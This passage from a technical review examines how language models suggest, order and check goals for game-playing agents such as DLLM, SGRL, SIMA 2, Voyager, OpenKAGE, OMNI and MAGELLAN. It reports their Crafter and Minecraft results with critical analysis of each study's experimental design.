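Later systems changed how the suggested goals affect learning. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) introduced DLLM, which applies the goals to imagined experience. DLLM trains a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, including the next image, the game's reward and a description of the change. The policy then practises on 15-step sequences that the world model generates.

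Every ten steps in Crafter, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 suggests five goals based on a caption of the real game. When a predicted description in an imagined sequence is similar enough to one of these goals, the agent earns an intrinsic reward. For K goals, the reward at step t is

rᵢₙₜ = α Σₖ wₖ iₖ, over the goals k first matched at step t

where wₖ is the similarity between the description and the goal, iₖ is the goal's current value and α sets the overall scale. Each goal can earn a reward only once in a sequence, much as in ELLM. Its value also declines over the course of training as the goal becomes familiar, which ELLM's filter doesn't do. An agent that has learned to collect wood therefore gains less and less from being told to collect it.

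Liu and colleagues tested both rules in Crafter. Performance dropped significantly when they allowed repeated rewards for the same goal within a sequence, which supports Du and colleagues' finding in a system that learns very differently. When they kept the goals' values constant, the agent did slightly better at first but significantly worse later. Doubling the scale α was catastrophic, probably because the agent pursued the suggested goals at the expense of the game's reward.

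Liu and colleagues also asked the language model for goals without telling it anything about the agent's situation. The agent did significantly worse, but still better than Dynalang, a system with a similar world model that received suggested goals as input but earned no intrinsic reward for reaching them. They think this is because some of the goals were reasonable anyway, so rewarding the agent for reaching them still gave it useful guidance.

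With GPT-4, DLLM achieved a Crafter score of 26.4% after 1 million steps and 38.1% after 5 million. With GPT-3.5, the scores were 24.4% and 37.6%, respectively. The best competing method at 1 million steps, Achievement Distillation, uses no language model and scored 21.8%. In a Minecraft task with rewards for 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, DLLM earned 10.0, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3, the world-model system it builds on. Liu and colleagues' final version (2025) also reports a 41.8% improvement over Dynalang in HomeGrid, a simulated house where the agent receives tasks in text.

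DLLM learns from the game's reward as well as the intrinsic one, so these results don't show how well it would explore without a task. This also makes it hard to compare with ELLM, which Du and colleagues designed to explore without the game's reward. Liu and colleagues list a Crafter reward of 6.0 for ELLM and 15.4 for DLLM. When Qi and colleagues reran ELLM in Craftax-Classic with a newer language model and a different learning algorithm, it earned 12.2.

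### Restricting actions to fit the goals

SGRL, Qi and colleagues' system from September 2025, uses suggested goals in two ways. The program that DeepSeek-R1 wrote generates three goals with priority weights, which the policy receives as part of its input. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the actions relevant to each goal, and the system blocks actions that are relevant to none of them. For "mine iron", the agent may use 5 of the game's 17 actions, which are moving in four directions and the "do" command. For "sleep", it may only sleep.

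The system varies how strictly it applies this mask. The probability that a blocked action becomes available starts at 1, falls to 0 after 40% of training and returns to 1 after 80%, so the language model's advice doesn't restrict the agent at the start or end of training. Every 2 million steps, a language model also updates the priority weights based on the agent's progress.

To measure the contribution of each part, Qi and colleagues trained versions without it in Craftax-Classic:

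| Version | Score after 5 million steps | Score after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGRL | 33.8% | 43.9% |
| Mask always applied | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| No mask | 30.9% | 40.0% |
| No priority weights | 30.4% | 35.3% |

A constant mask works well early on but holds the agent back later, perhaps because the agent can't ignore wrong advice from the language model. The priority weights matter more in the long run. Without them, the program didn't set collecting a diamond as a goal until after 9 million steps. The full system gave that goal a small weight much earlier, so the agent had more time to practise it.

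The version of SGRL without a mask also gives a better comparison with ELLM's goals. ELLM scored 28.4% after 5 million steps in the same game, so most of the difference between the two systems disappears when SGRL can't block actions. The remaining difference of 2.5 points is about one standard deviation across ELLM's runs.

SGRL also started with much more information about the test, because the prompt for writing its program lists all 22 achievements and describes the materials and tools they require. SGRL's results therefore show how efficiently an agent can pursue a known list of goals, but provide little evidence that a language model can work out what is worth doing in an unfamiliar game.

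PPO, the algorithm without a language model, ran much faster than the other systems, at about 13,500 steps per second compared with 1,850 for SGRL and 90 for ELLM. At these speeds, 5 million steps take PPO about 6 minutes, SGRL 45 minutes and ELLM over 15 hours. PPO had the lowest score after 5 million steps, but it could have taken many more steps in the time the other systems needed. Learning from fewer steps is more valuable on a physical robot, where each step is slow, than in a simulator built for speed.

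In the original Crafter, SGRL scored 30.5% after 5 million steps, well below DLLM's 38.1%. At the speed Qi and colleagues measured, this training took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, whereas DLLM needed nearly 11 days on the same type. DLLM's world model therefore seems to help it learn more from each step of the game, but DLLM needs much more computing time.

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues built a dataset of preferred goals from records of play in Craftax-Classic. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to favour those goals, then used it to guide a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent collected diamonds earlier than the best previous methods in the comparison and achieved the highest score and reward. Fine-tuning addresses the inappropriate goals that general models propose, but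 it requires data from the game before the agent starts learning, so this approach is less useful in a game that nobody has explored.

### Self-improvement in SIMA 2

SIMA 2 applies suggested goals to an agent that can already play. The SIMA Team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, on recordings of people playing 3D games, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the team's tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 begins self-improvement with general skills such as walking, using menus and gathering resources, whereas an ELLM agent has to discover every skill from random actions.

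In each round of self-improvement, the agent attempts instructions from the task setter, the reward model (the Gemini judge) scores the attempts, and the agent trains on them. The improved agent then generates the attempts for the next round. No person demonstrates the tasks or judges the results during this process.

The SIMA Team can also include the agent's evaluation results in the task setter's prompt, so that the task setter sets more tasks involving the agent's weak skills. Within an episode, the task setter can track the agent's progress and choose tasks that seem interesting and likely to lead to learning.

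The team's first experiment used the fixed set of tasks in ASKA and left out the task setter to test whether the agent could improve just by practising and learning from its scores. Over successive rounds, it learned to find objects it had not known, including a rain collector and a workshop hut.

This is the only self-improvement experiment that includes a comparison with people. The agent's average score eventually exceeded that of experienced players, but it did not outscore them on every task. It had also practised these tasks repeatedly, whereas the people had general experience of the game. The result therefore shows that the agent became very good at a short list of tasks, as scored by the reward model, but not that it plays ASKA better overall than an experienced person.

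For the second experiment, the team added the task setter and prompted it to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering, crafting, using menus and building. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games. The task setter gave it more practice until it learned to use the menu. The resulting agent got much further through ASKA's technology tree than the original SIMA 2, and it also outperformed the team's earlier agent, SIMA 1.

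The improved agent had practised in ASKA and the other two had not, so this comparison shows the value of the whole process but not of Gemini's choice of tasks. Any varied practice in the game might have produced some of the improvement. Measuring the effect of Gemini's choices would have required training another agent for the same time on tasks chosen at random or by people. In the technology-tree test, people chose the order of the instructions, so the test doesn't show that the agent could plan its own way through the tree.

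The third experiment tested whether training in some worlds helps in others. The agent trained in urban Genie 3 worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and also improved on most of the test tasks in natural settings. It had not trained in those settings, so it can't simply have memorised the routes. But the tasks mostly involved finding and reaching things, and the scores again came from Gemini. The experiment is therefore better evidence that navigation skills transfer between worlds than that an agent can keep learning new kinds of skill without limit.

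## Storing completed tasks as reusable programs

Voyager saves each program that completes a task so that GPT-4 can use it when writing later programs. It does not change GPT-4's weights, whereas ELLM adjusts the weights of a network.

### From a task to a stored program

Suppose the next task is "Craft 1 stone shovel", which takes one cobblestone and two sticks. The system gives GPT-4 the task, the agent's state, some general advice from GPT-3.5, a set of ready-made functions and the five saved programs that look most relevant. GPT-4 writes a plan and then a program. Wang and colleagues instruct it to keep the program general, because later programs may reuse it, and to check for materials instead of assuming the agent has them.

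The system then runs the program in the game. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first attempt fails and the ready-made functions report why: the agent needs two more planks to make sticks, and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 receives these messages with its old code, any error reports and the critic's advice. It explains what went wrong and rewrites the program, which now works roughly like this:

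```
if the agent has too little cobblestone: mine some
if the agent has fewer than 2 sticks:
    if it has fewer than 2 acacia planks:
        mine 1 acacia log and craft planks from it
    craft sticks
craft 1 stone shovel
```

If the agent now has a stone shovel, the critic should pass the task. If not, GPT-4 revises the program again, unless it has reached the four-round limit.

After a program passes, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector, much as SentenceBERT does with captions in ELLM. The library stores the program under that vector.

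Suppose a later task is to collect gravel, which is quicker to dig with a shovel. The system makes another vector from GPT-3.5's advice about the task and the latest messages from the game, then retrieves the five programs whose vectors are closest to it. If the shovel program is one of them, GPT-4 can write a gravel program that calls it whenever the agent has no shovel. GPT-4 can also copy and adapt parts of the code.

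Wang and colleagues tested retrieval on 309 samples. The right program ranked first for 80.2% of samples and in the top five for 96.5%, so retrieving five programs instead of one cut the misses from about 61 to about 11. They don't explain how they decided which program was right for each sample. The test also doesn't measure whether the retrieved programs work.

### How faults get into the library

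The shovel program looks only for acacia wood. An agent with no planks or sticks could not use it to make a shovel in a spruce forest. The critic can't detect this limitation because it checks the result of one run in one place.

Another program that Wang and colleagues publish, which crafts planks, has a bug. It looks for a log in the inventory and stores the wood type. If there is no log, the program mines one but doesn't update the stored type, so it has no valid name for the planks it should craft. The program works when the agent already has a log, which may be how it passed. A later program that calls it with an empty inventory will fail the first time and probably succeed the second, since the agent will then have the log.

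A false positive from the critic can do more damage. Suppose a program for killing a zombie never lands a blow, but the critic passes it because there is old rotten flesh in the inventory. GPT-3.5 writes the description from the code, so the library would list it as a program that kills zombies. GPT-4 might then call it in a program for collecting more rotten flesh. When that program fails, GPT-4 revises the new code, although the fault is in the old code. GPT-4 may work around the problem, or it may use up its four rounds, in which case an achievable task goes on the list of failures. If the critic makes the same mistake with the new program, the library gains a second faulty program that depends on the first.

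Voyager has no routine step for retesting or removing stored programs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, names quality control as a weakness of libraries that agents write for themselves. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of Voyager's stored programs were faulty.

The format of the programs also limits their reuse. GPT-4 must write functions whose only input is the game character, so a program can't take a quantity or a material. One published example smelts five pieces of raw iron, and another catches five fish. An agent that needs three fish has to catch too many or write another program.

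### Results from 160 iterations

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager and three other agents three times each, for 160 rounds of writing and running code (prompting iterations). Voyager found an average of 63 different items, with a range of 58 to 67. AutoGPT, the best of the other agents, found 11, 22 and 25 in its three runs, so Voyager's average was 3.3 times as high. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents.

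The next table shows the average number of iterations an agent took to make its first tool of each material, with the number of successful runs in brackets. The remaining two agents, ReAct and Reflexion, never made a tool.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 135 (3/3) | None (0/3) |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | None (0/3) |
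| Voyager | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

Wang and colleagues report that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than the other agents, a ratio they get by dividing AutoGPT's average of 92 iterations by Voyager's 6. AutoGPT's average is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 72 iterations. The paper's item lists show no tools in one of AutoGPT's three runs, but its table shows AutoGPT reaching iron tools in all three. The lists and the table may come from different runs.

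Voyager's library of stored programs made little difference at first. Without it, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly, and the difference for iron tools was within the variation between runs. The library helped later, when the version without it tended to stop finding new items. Voyager made diamond tools in one of three runs with the library and none of three without it, which is weak evidence that the library helped.

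Wang and colleagues' system found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 set and checked the tasks in both cases.

### Four tasks in a new world

To test whether the skills carried over, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before. Here GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals instead of choosing what to do. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations:

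| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | None (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without the library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the library mainly saved time, cutting the average number of iterations by 22% to 47%. AutoGPT succeeded four times with the library and never without it. The programs were therefore useful to an agent that had not written them. Network weights would be much harder to share between agents in this way.

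The new tasks included many steps that Voyager had already done. During exploration, one run had collected iron, gold, redstone and a diamond, the main materials for the compass, the sword and the pickaxe. The test is good evidence that the agent can recombine familiar steps, but weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

The scarcity of diamond tools in the exploration runs may have had as much to do with which tasks GPT-4 chose as with what the agent could do. Only one of those runs produced a diamond tool, after 102 iterations, but an agent starting from nothing made a diamond pickaxe in about 19 iterations when asked to. Even without the library, two attempts in three succeeded.

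A further control, giving the agent an unrelated library, would have tested whether any five working programs in the prompt help GPT-4 write better code, whatever they do. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, use such a control for other Minecraft agents on assigned tasks. They reset the world and inventory, then compare agents that have related experience, unrelated experience, related experience in shuffled order, or none. Related experience produced no stable gain, which shows that stored experience does not automatically help. The result may not apply to Voyager, however, because their agents often failed at early steps such as collecting wood.

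### What the set-up supplies

Voyager starts with a good deal of help. Wang and colleagues wrote functions that carry out whole activities:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `exploreUntil` | Travels in a given direction until the agent finds something or time runs out |
| `mineBlock` | Finds blocks of a given kind within 32 blocks, goes to them, mines them and collects the result |
| `craftItem` | Walks to a nearby crafting table and makes an item |
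| `smeltItem` | Walks to a nearby furnace, adds fuel, waits and takes out the product |
| `killMob` | Attacks a nearby creature and collects what it drops |

Mineflayer supplies the path-finding, so GPT-4 doesn't have to work out how to get around a hill or aim at a tree. If the agent dies, it comes back near the closest ground with its inventory intact, and it gets its crafting table and furnace back after each program. The messages about missing materials also reveal recipes, so an agent that tries to make an iron chestplate with one ingot learns that it needs seven more.

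GPT-4 also starts with information about Minecraft from its training text. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, uses rotten flesh as an example. An agent has to come across a zombie and recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh. GPT-4's training text already included that fact, whereas a person new to the game would have to discover it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to test GPT-4's ability to keep learning and did not try to solve vision or motor control. Results from the SIMA Team in December 2025 suggest that this left out much of the difficulty. Gemini Flash-Lite and Pro, playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse and without gameplay training, had success rates of 3.2% and 7.0% across ten games and research environments, even after considerable work on the prompts.

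An agent built on Flash-Lite came close to human performance in these environments after training on gameplay, so the low scores reflect a lack of practice at acting in games more than a limit on what such a model can learn. The scores aren't directly comparable with Voyager's results because the models, games and tasks differ. But they make it unlikely that GPT-4 could have matched Voyager's results from the screen alone.

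General models have since improved at playing Minecraft. In *MineExplorer* (2026), which tests how well multimodal models explore the game, Claude Opus 4.6 scores clearly higher than Claude Opus 4.5. These tests differ from the SIMA Team's, so the scores don't replace the 3.2% and 7.0% figures.

### Voyager with newer models

Writing code, running it and managing saved skills are now standard features of coding agents, as *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) points out. One might expect Voyager itself to do much better with a newer model. Reruns from 2025 and 2026 don't show this:

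| Model | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (3/3) | 19 (3/3) | 25 (2/3) | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 (6/6) | 13 (6/6) | 34 (6/6) | 99 (2/6) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6/6) | 24 (6/6) | 60 (4/6) | 94 (1/6) |

The GPT-4o figures are from Smyth and Suglia, who counted only pickaxes and stopped each run after 30 iterations. They suspect that prompts written for GPT-4 suited the newer model less well. Shi, Yuan and Liu ran Voyager's published code to get the figures in the last two rows (*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, 2026). GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next are small models, so these results don't show what Voyager could do with the strongest models of late 2026.

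Shi and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of tasks and retested them on earlier tasks each time they mastered a new one. Voyager's success on the earlier tasks fell rapidly, although Wang and colleagues had presented its program library as a way to reduce this kind of forgetting. Saving a program evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do the task, possibly because, as similar programs accumulate, the right one drops out of the five that the system retrieves.

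When Voyager used Qwen3-Coder-Next, hardly any of its stored programs called one another, so few complex skills were built directly on simpler ones. The small number of calls limits how far a fault can spread through them, though GPT-4 or its replacement can still copy faulty code from a retrieved program.

### Repairing stored programs

Shi and colleagues address these problems with the Programmatic Skill Network (PSN), a system that records which programs call which others. When a task fails, a language model traces the failure back through the programs that ran and repairs those at fault, including programs that passed long ago. In the zombie example, PSN could repair the old program as well as the new one that called it.

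Constant repairs could break programs that usually work, so PSN changes reliable programs less often. It gives each program a value V, its success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the program runs more often. The probability of updating a program after a failure is

P = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−5(0.6 − V))) + 0.1

PSN has an 89% chance of updating a program with a value of 0.2 and a 26% chance of updating one with a value of 0.9. It also merges duplicates and replaces narrow programs with general ones that take inputs. It reverses such a change if the success rate on three recent related tasks falls by more than 20%.

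PSN made diamond tools in all six runs with each model, after an average of 35 iterations with GPT-5-mini and 49 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Without the repair step, it made iron tools about as fast but made no diamond tools in three runs. This suggests that repairing old programs matters most for long tasks, where many programs have to work together.

Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reorganise Voyager's library of 58 programs once at the end, then tested it on a fixed sequence of tasks. The reorganised library succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 85% for PSN. They describe PSN as working through a stream of tasks it is given, so these results are about maintaining skills, not choosing goals.

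### Starting without the ready-made functions

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*, removed Voyager's ready-made functions. They argue that a function such as `mineBlock` contains much of what the agent should learn, including how to search, travel, dig and collect. Their version of Voyager used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Mineflayer's basic commands, which still include path-finding. It ran for 30 game days on hard difficulty, with ten groups of three agents, and the agents within a group shared nothing.

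Only one of the 30 agents made diamond tools. Most reached iron tools within about four days and got no further. They died 229 times each on average, and 88% of those deaths had the same cause as an earlier one and happened in nearly the same place. Agents lose little by dying repeatedly because they keep their inventory, and Voyager does not record where or how they died.

A simpler agent that set itself a goal each morning and wrote one short program at a time did better, with no skill library and no memory from one day to the next. Sixteen of 30 such agents made diamond tools, and they died 28 times each on average. Part of the difference may be that short programs let an agent respond to what has just happened, whereas Voyager's critic and GPT-4's revisions come only after a whole program has run. But Yuan and colleagues also left out Voyager's questions and answers about the game and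 changed its overall aim to surviving, exploring and building. They present the result as a test of their adaptation, not of the original system.

OpenKAGE, the paper's own system, adds memory and shared skills to the simpler agent. Three agents explore separate copies of the world. At the end of each day, each records what happened and writes functions based on code that worked. The functions must take inputs such as item names and quantities, and all three agents can use them the next day. The system counts how often each function runs without an error, and the agent that wrote a function revises or withdraws it if it keeps failing.

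With the same model, 24 of 30 OpenKAGE agents made diamond tools, six obtained obsidian and four reached the Nether, a second world that players enter through an obsidian portal. None of the Voyager agents or simpler agents obtained obsidian. When Yuan and colleagues stopped the OpenKAGE agents from sharing, two still obtained obsidian and one reached the Nether. With so few successes, it is hard to tell how much sharing contributed.

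By day 30, each agent could use about 132 functions, of which it had written about 44. More than 60% of calls were to functions written by other agents, and 94% of those calls finished without an error. But a function can finish without achieving anything, and OpenKAGE has no separate check for this. The agent itself judges whether the day's code achieved its purpose, so functions wrongly judged successful can still enter the library.

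Yuan and colleagues also gave one group's stored knowledge and functions to new agents that used a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Seven of nine obtained diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without them. Every world in these experiments had the same seed, and therefore the same terrain, so recorded locations could have helped the new agents. The system instructs agents to leave coordinates out of shared records, but the researchers did not check whether they did. Voyager's test avoids this problem because it used a new world, where stored locations would have been useless.

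*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RATs, a robotics system in which a team of agents proposes its own practice tasks and saves the successful functions for other agents to use.

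## Choosing the order and difficulty of goals

How much an agent achieves depends partly on which goals it attempts and when. Voyager made diamond tools more reliably when researchers assigned it the goal of making a diamond pickaxe than when it set its own tasks.

Order matters because many goals are nearly impossible until the agent has learned others. Suppose a goal takes four steps in a row and an untrained agent gets each step right 5% of the time. It reaches the goal about once in 160,000 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. If it first practises the first three steps until it gets each right 90% of the time, it reaches the goal about once in 27 attempts, which is often enough to start learning from the reward.

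A goal can also come too late, since an agent that already succeeds at collecting wood 99% of the time learns little by collecting more. The useful goals are neither too hard nor too easy, and they change as the agent improves. A system therefore needs evidence of what the agent can do now to order goals well. ELLM has almost no such evidence beyond its once-per-episode filter.

### GPT-4's judgement of difficulty in Voyager

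In Voyager, GPT-4 chooses the next task using lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed, which Wang and colleagues treat as a record of the limits of its abilities. If the agent has crafted a stone pickaxe but failed to mine a diamond, iron is a sensible next step, because mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe and mining diamonds requires an iron one. GPT-4 can also adapt the order to the landscape. In an example from the paper, an agent in a desert should learn to gather sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

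However, the lists are weak evidence of the agent's ability. A task goes on the first list after one success and on the second after four failed rounds, whatever the cause. Neither list shows how reliably the agent can do a task or how close it came to succeeding. GPT-4 can propose a failed task again later, but it has to guess when the agent is ready.

### The random and manual curricula

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4's choices against two alternatives. In the first, the system picked each new task at random from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of different items the agent found fell by 93%, which would leave about four of Voyager's usual 63, no better than the Reflexion agent, which found five without a curriculum.

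This is strong evidence that an agent needs some sensible order, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 is good at judging readiness, because a random order is easy to beat. The items Voyager found included a clock and a diamond sword, and an agent with an empty inventory has little chance of making either in four rounds.

The random curriculum also seems to have had no way to break the task of getting an item into steps. When GPT-4 split assigned tasks into subgoals, the agent nearly always succeeded, even without its skill library. Some of the 93% drop may therefore come from losing this planning. A harder test would compare GPT-4 with a simple rule, such as trying the items with the fewest prerequisites first.

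The second alternative was a manual curriculum with ten tasks:

1. Mine 3 wood logs
2. Craft 1 crafting table
3. Craft 1 wooden pickaxe
4. Mine 11 cobblestone
5. Craft 1 stone pickaxe
6. Craft 1 furnace
7. Mine 3 iron ore
8. Smelt 3 iron ore
9. Craft 1 iron pickaxe
10. Mine 1 diamond

The hand-written list led to fewer discoveries than GPT-4's curriculum, and Wang and colleagues point out that such a list takes expertise to write and ignores the agent's current situation. But this list is a direct route to one diamond, so an agent that completed every task would have only about a dozen kinds of item, counting planks and sticks, and would score badly on a count of different items. Someone writing a list to collect as many kinds of item as possible would have added fishing, shearing sheep and making armour. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well people can design curricula for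 exploration.

### Learning progress

Another approach is to measure the agent's success rate on each goal and practise the goals with the most learning progress, meaning recent change in that rate. Many systems use the absolute value of the change, so that the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget. In this invented example, the system chooses each goal in proportion to its absolute learning progress:

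| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Absolute learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 98% | 99% | 1 point | 2% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 61% |
| Drink water | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 37% |
| Collect iron | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

The agent spends most of its time on the pickaxe, some on relearning to find water, and almost none on wood, without anyone having to specify in advance which goals are hard.

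In the last row, the agent has never collected iron, so its learning progress on that goal is zero, as it would be for an impossible goal. Learning progress therefore can't be used to identify iron as a goal the agent will soon be ready for and should try. Most systems deal with this weakness by choosing some goals at random.

Learning progress also doesn't measure how much practising one goal helps the agent with others. The pickaxe goal is worth more than its 25 points because the agent needs a pickaxe to mine stone, and needs stone for much else. A large set of goals may also contain many variations of the same task, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and the agent can make progress on each without learning much that is new.

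### OMNI and the problem of dull tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses these variations by combining learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting, meaning roughly that they are worthwhile and sufficiently new. People may not agree with the model's judgement.

OMNI regularly tests the agent on every task in a fixed set. It first corrects each success rate for luck:

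corrected rate = (agent's rate − random rate) / (1 − random rate)

where the random rate is how often an agent that acts at random succeeds. If that is 20% and the trained agent succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected rate is 50%. OMNI then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate, one of which responds more slowly, and computes

learning progress = |f(recent average) − f(slower average)|, with f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

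The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 0% to 10% counts as 0.50, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as only 0.015. This favours tasks that the agent is just beginning to manage.

OMNI then uses the language model to label each task as interesting or boring. It labels the task with the highest success rate, say "collect wood", as interesting and prompts the model to pick out the remaining tasks that are boring in comparison, which might be "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood". It repeats this with the unlabelled task with the next-highest success rate until every task has a label. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practises it.

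Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in a version of Crafter without the survival tasks. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 numerical variations and 1,023 stand-ins for tasks far beyond the agent, which always counted as failures. The table gives medians over ten runs of 100 million steps, where a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time:

| Method | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
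|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Random choice did badly largely because 91% of the tasks were designed to be impossible, so the comparison between the other two methods is more informative. OMNI even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them, probably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can collect three pieces without special training.

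GPT-3's labels worked almost as well as perfect ones, but its prompt showed it the kind of task to filter out. In the first of three worked examples, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces as boring. Zhang and colleagues had created the 90 boring tasks in the same way. The result therefore shows that filtering out such variations helps, but not that GPT-3 would have recognised them as boring without the examples. OMNI also beat learning progress alone when the distracting tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks in different words.

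The benefit was smaller in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions. The agent learned eight tasks with OMNI, four with learning progress and one with random choice. The prompt again explained which tasks to reject, in this case recombinations of things the agent could already do.

In a third test, GPT-4 invented the tasks instead of sorting a fixed set. The agent worked in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulation of a kitchen. GPT-4 received a list of tasks the agent completed more than 60% of the time and a list of tasks the agent couldn't do yet, but no worked examples. It suggested three new tasks at a time and wrote each one as a sequence of states that a program could check, such as seeing a knife and then holding it. Learning progress determined how often the agent practised each task in the growing set.

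The agent learned 13 tasks with OMNI, two when new tasks were generated randomly and selected by learning progress, and none when selection was random too. However, Zhang and colleagues evaluated each agent only on tasks from its own training, and part of OMNI's lead comes from setting easier tasks. GPT-4 proposed tasks as simple as locating the coffee machine, while the random ones could require up to ten states in a row, such as picking up and breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. A good curriculum should start with easier tasks, but testing every agent on the same tasks would have shown more clearly how much each could do.

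OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a successor to OMNI, uses a language model to write the code for whole simulated environments and the checks for success in them, so its tasks aren't limited to an existing environment such as a simulated kitchen.

### Predicting progress over thousands of goals

Testing an agent on every task takes too much computation when there are tens of thousands of them. Updating a goal's estimated success rate only when the agent practises that goal takes less computation, but leaves most of the estimates out of date. Researchers have also sorted goals into groups by hand and tracked one success rate per group, which requires an expert and hides differences within each group.

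Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, instead train a language model to predict the agent's success from the text of the goal. The agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters, which learns to act by reinforcement learning. A second copy of the model reads a goal and outputs the probability that the agent will achieve it. After each batch of practice, MAGELLAN adjusts this copy to fit the latest successes and failures. It also keeps older versions of the predictor, so it can compute

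learning progress on g = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C(g) is the predicted probability of achieving goal g. The predictor represents similar goals in similar ways, so a success at growing one plant can raise its estimate for another that the agent has never tried to grow. When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, the predictions were poor.

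The experiments used Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. A goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene, and the scene determines whether the goal is possible. "Grow lion", for example, is impossible in a scene without water, because the agent must first grow plants, which need water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, 16% involved only picking something up, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

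After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. The method with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, but Gaven and colleagues had put all the impossible goals in a separate group, so it could discard 20,000 goals at once. They note that it would have failed completely without that group.

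MAGELLAN also gave useful predictions for goals outside the training set. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.11, close to the 0.09 for expert groups. Separate tracking had an average gap of 0.53 because it assumes a success rate of zero for any goal it has not seen. MAGELLAN was least accurate on goals involving carnivores, with a gap of 0.30.

Another test replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent had been making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as similar and kept practising them, about as effectively as the method with expert groups. When the agent had stopped making progress on anything, the expert groups led to new progress sooner. If every estimate of progress is zero, MAGELLAN has to pick goals at random until the agent succeeds at something new.

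Better predictions of success therefore don't fully solve the problem of goals the agent has never achieved. More detailed evidence of how the agent fails might help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with vision could notice when an agent comes close to peeling an egg, even if it has earned no reward. The multi-agent system that chooses maps based on videos of a team's fights already uses such evidence, and SIMA 2's task setter can observe the agent's play. Another option is to work out before training which goals are likely to prepare the agent for others.

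### What a practice decision is worth

Pappalardo and colleagues take this second approach, and begin by asking what an ideal curriculum would maximise. Suppose each goal m has an importance w(m), and the aim is the highest weighted success rate at the end of training. In simplified notation, the value of practising m next is

V(m) = w(m) · G(m) + Σ w(m′) · G(m → m′) + F(m)

G(m) is the expected immediate gain on m itself, and G(m → m′) is the expected immediate gain on another goal m′. F(m) is the expected weighted gain from all later practice, assuming the best possible choices from then on.

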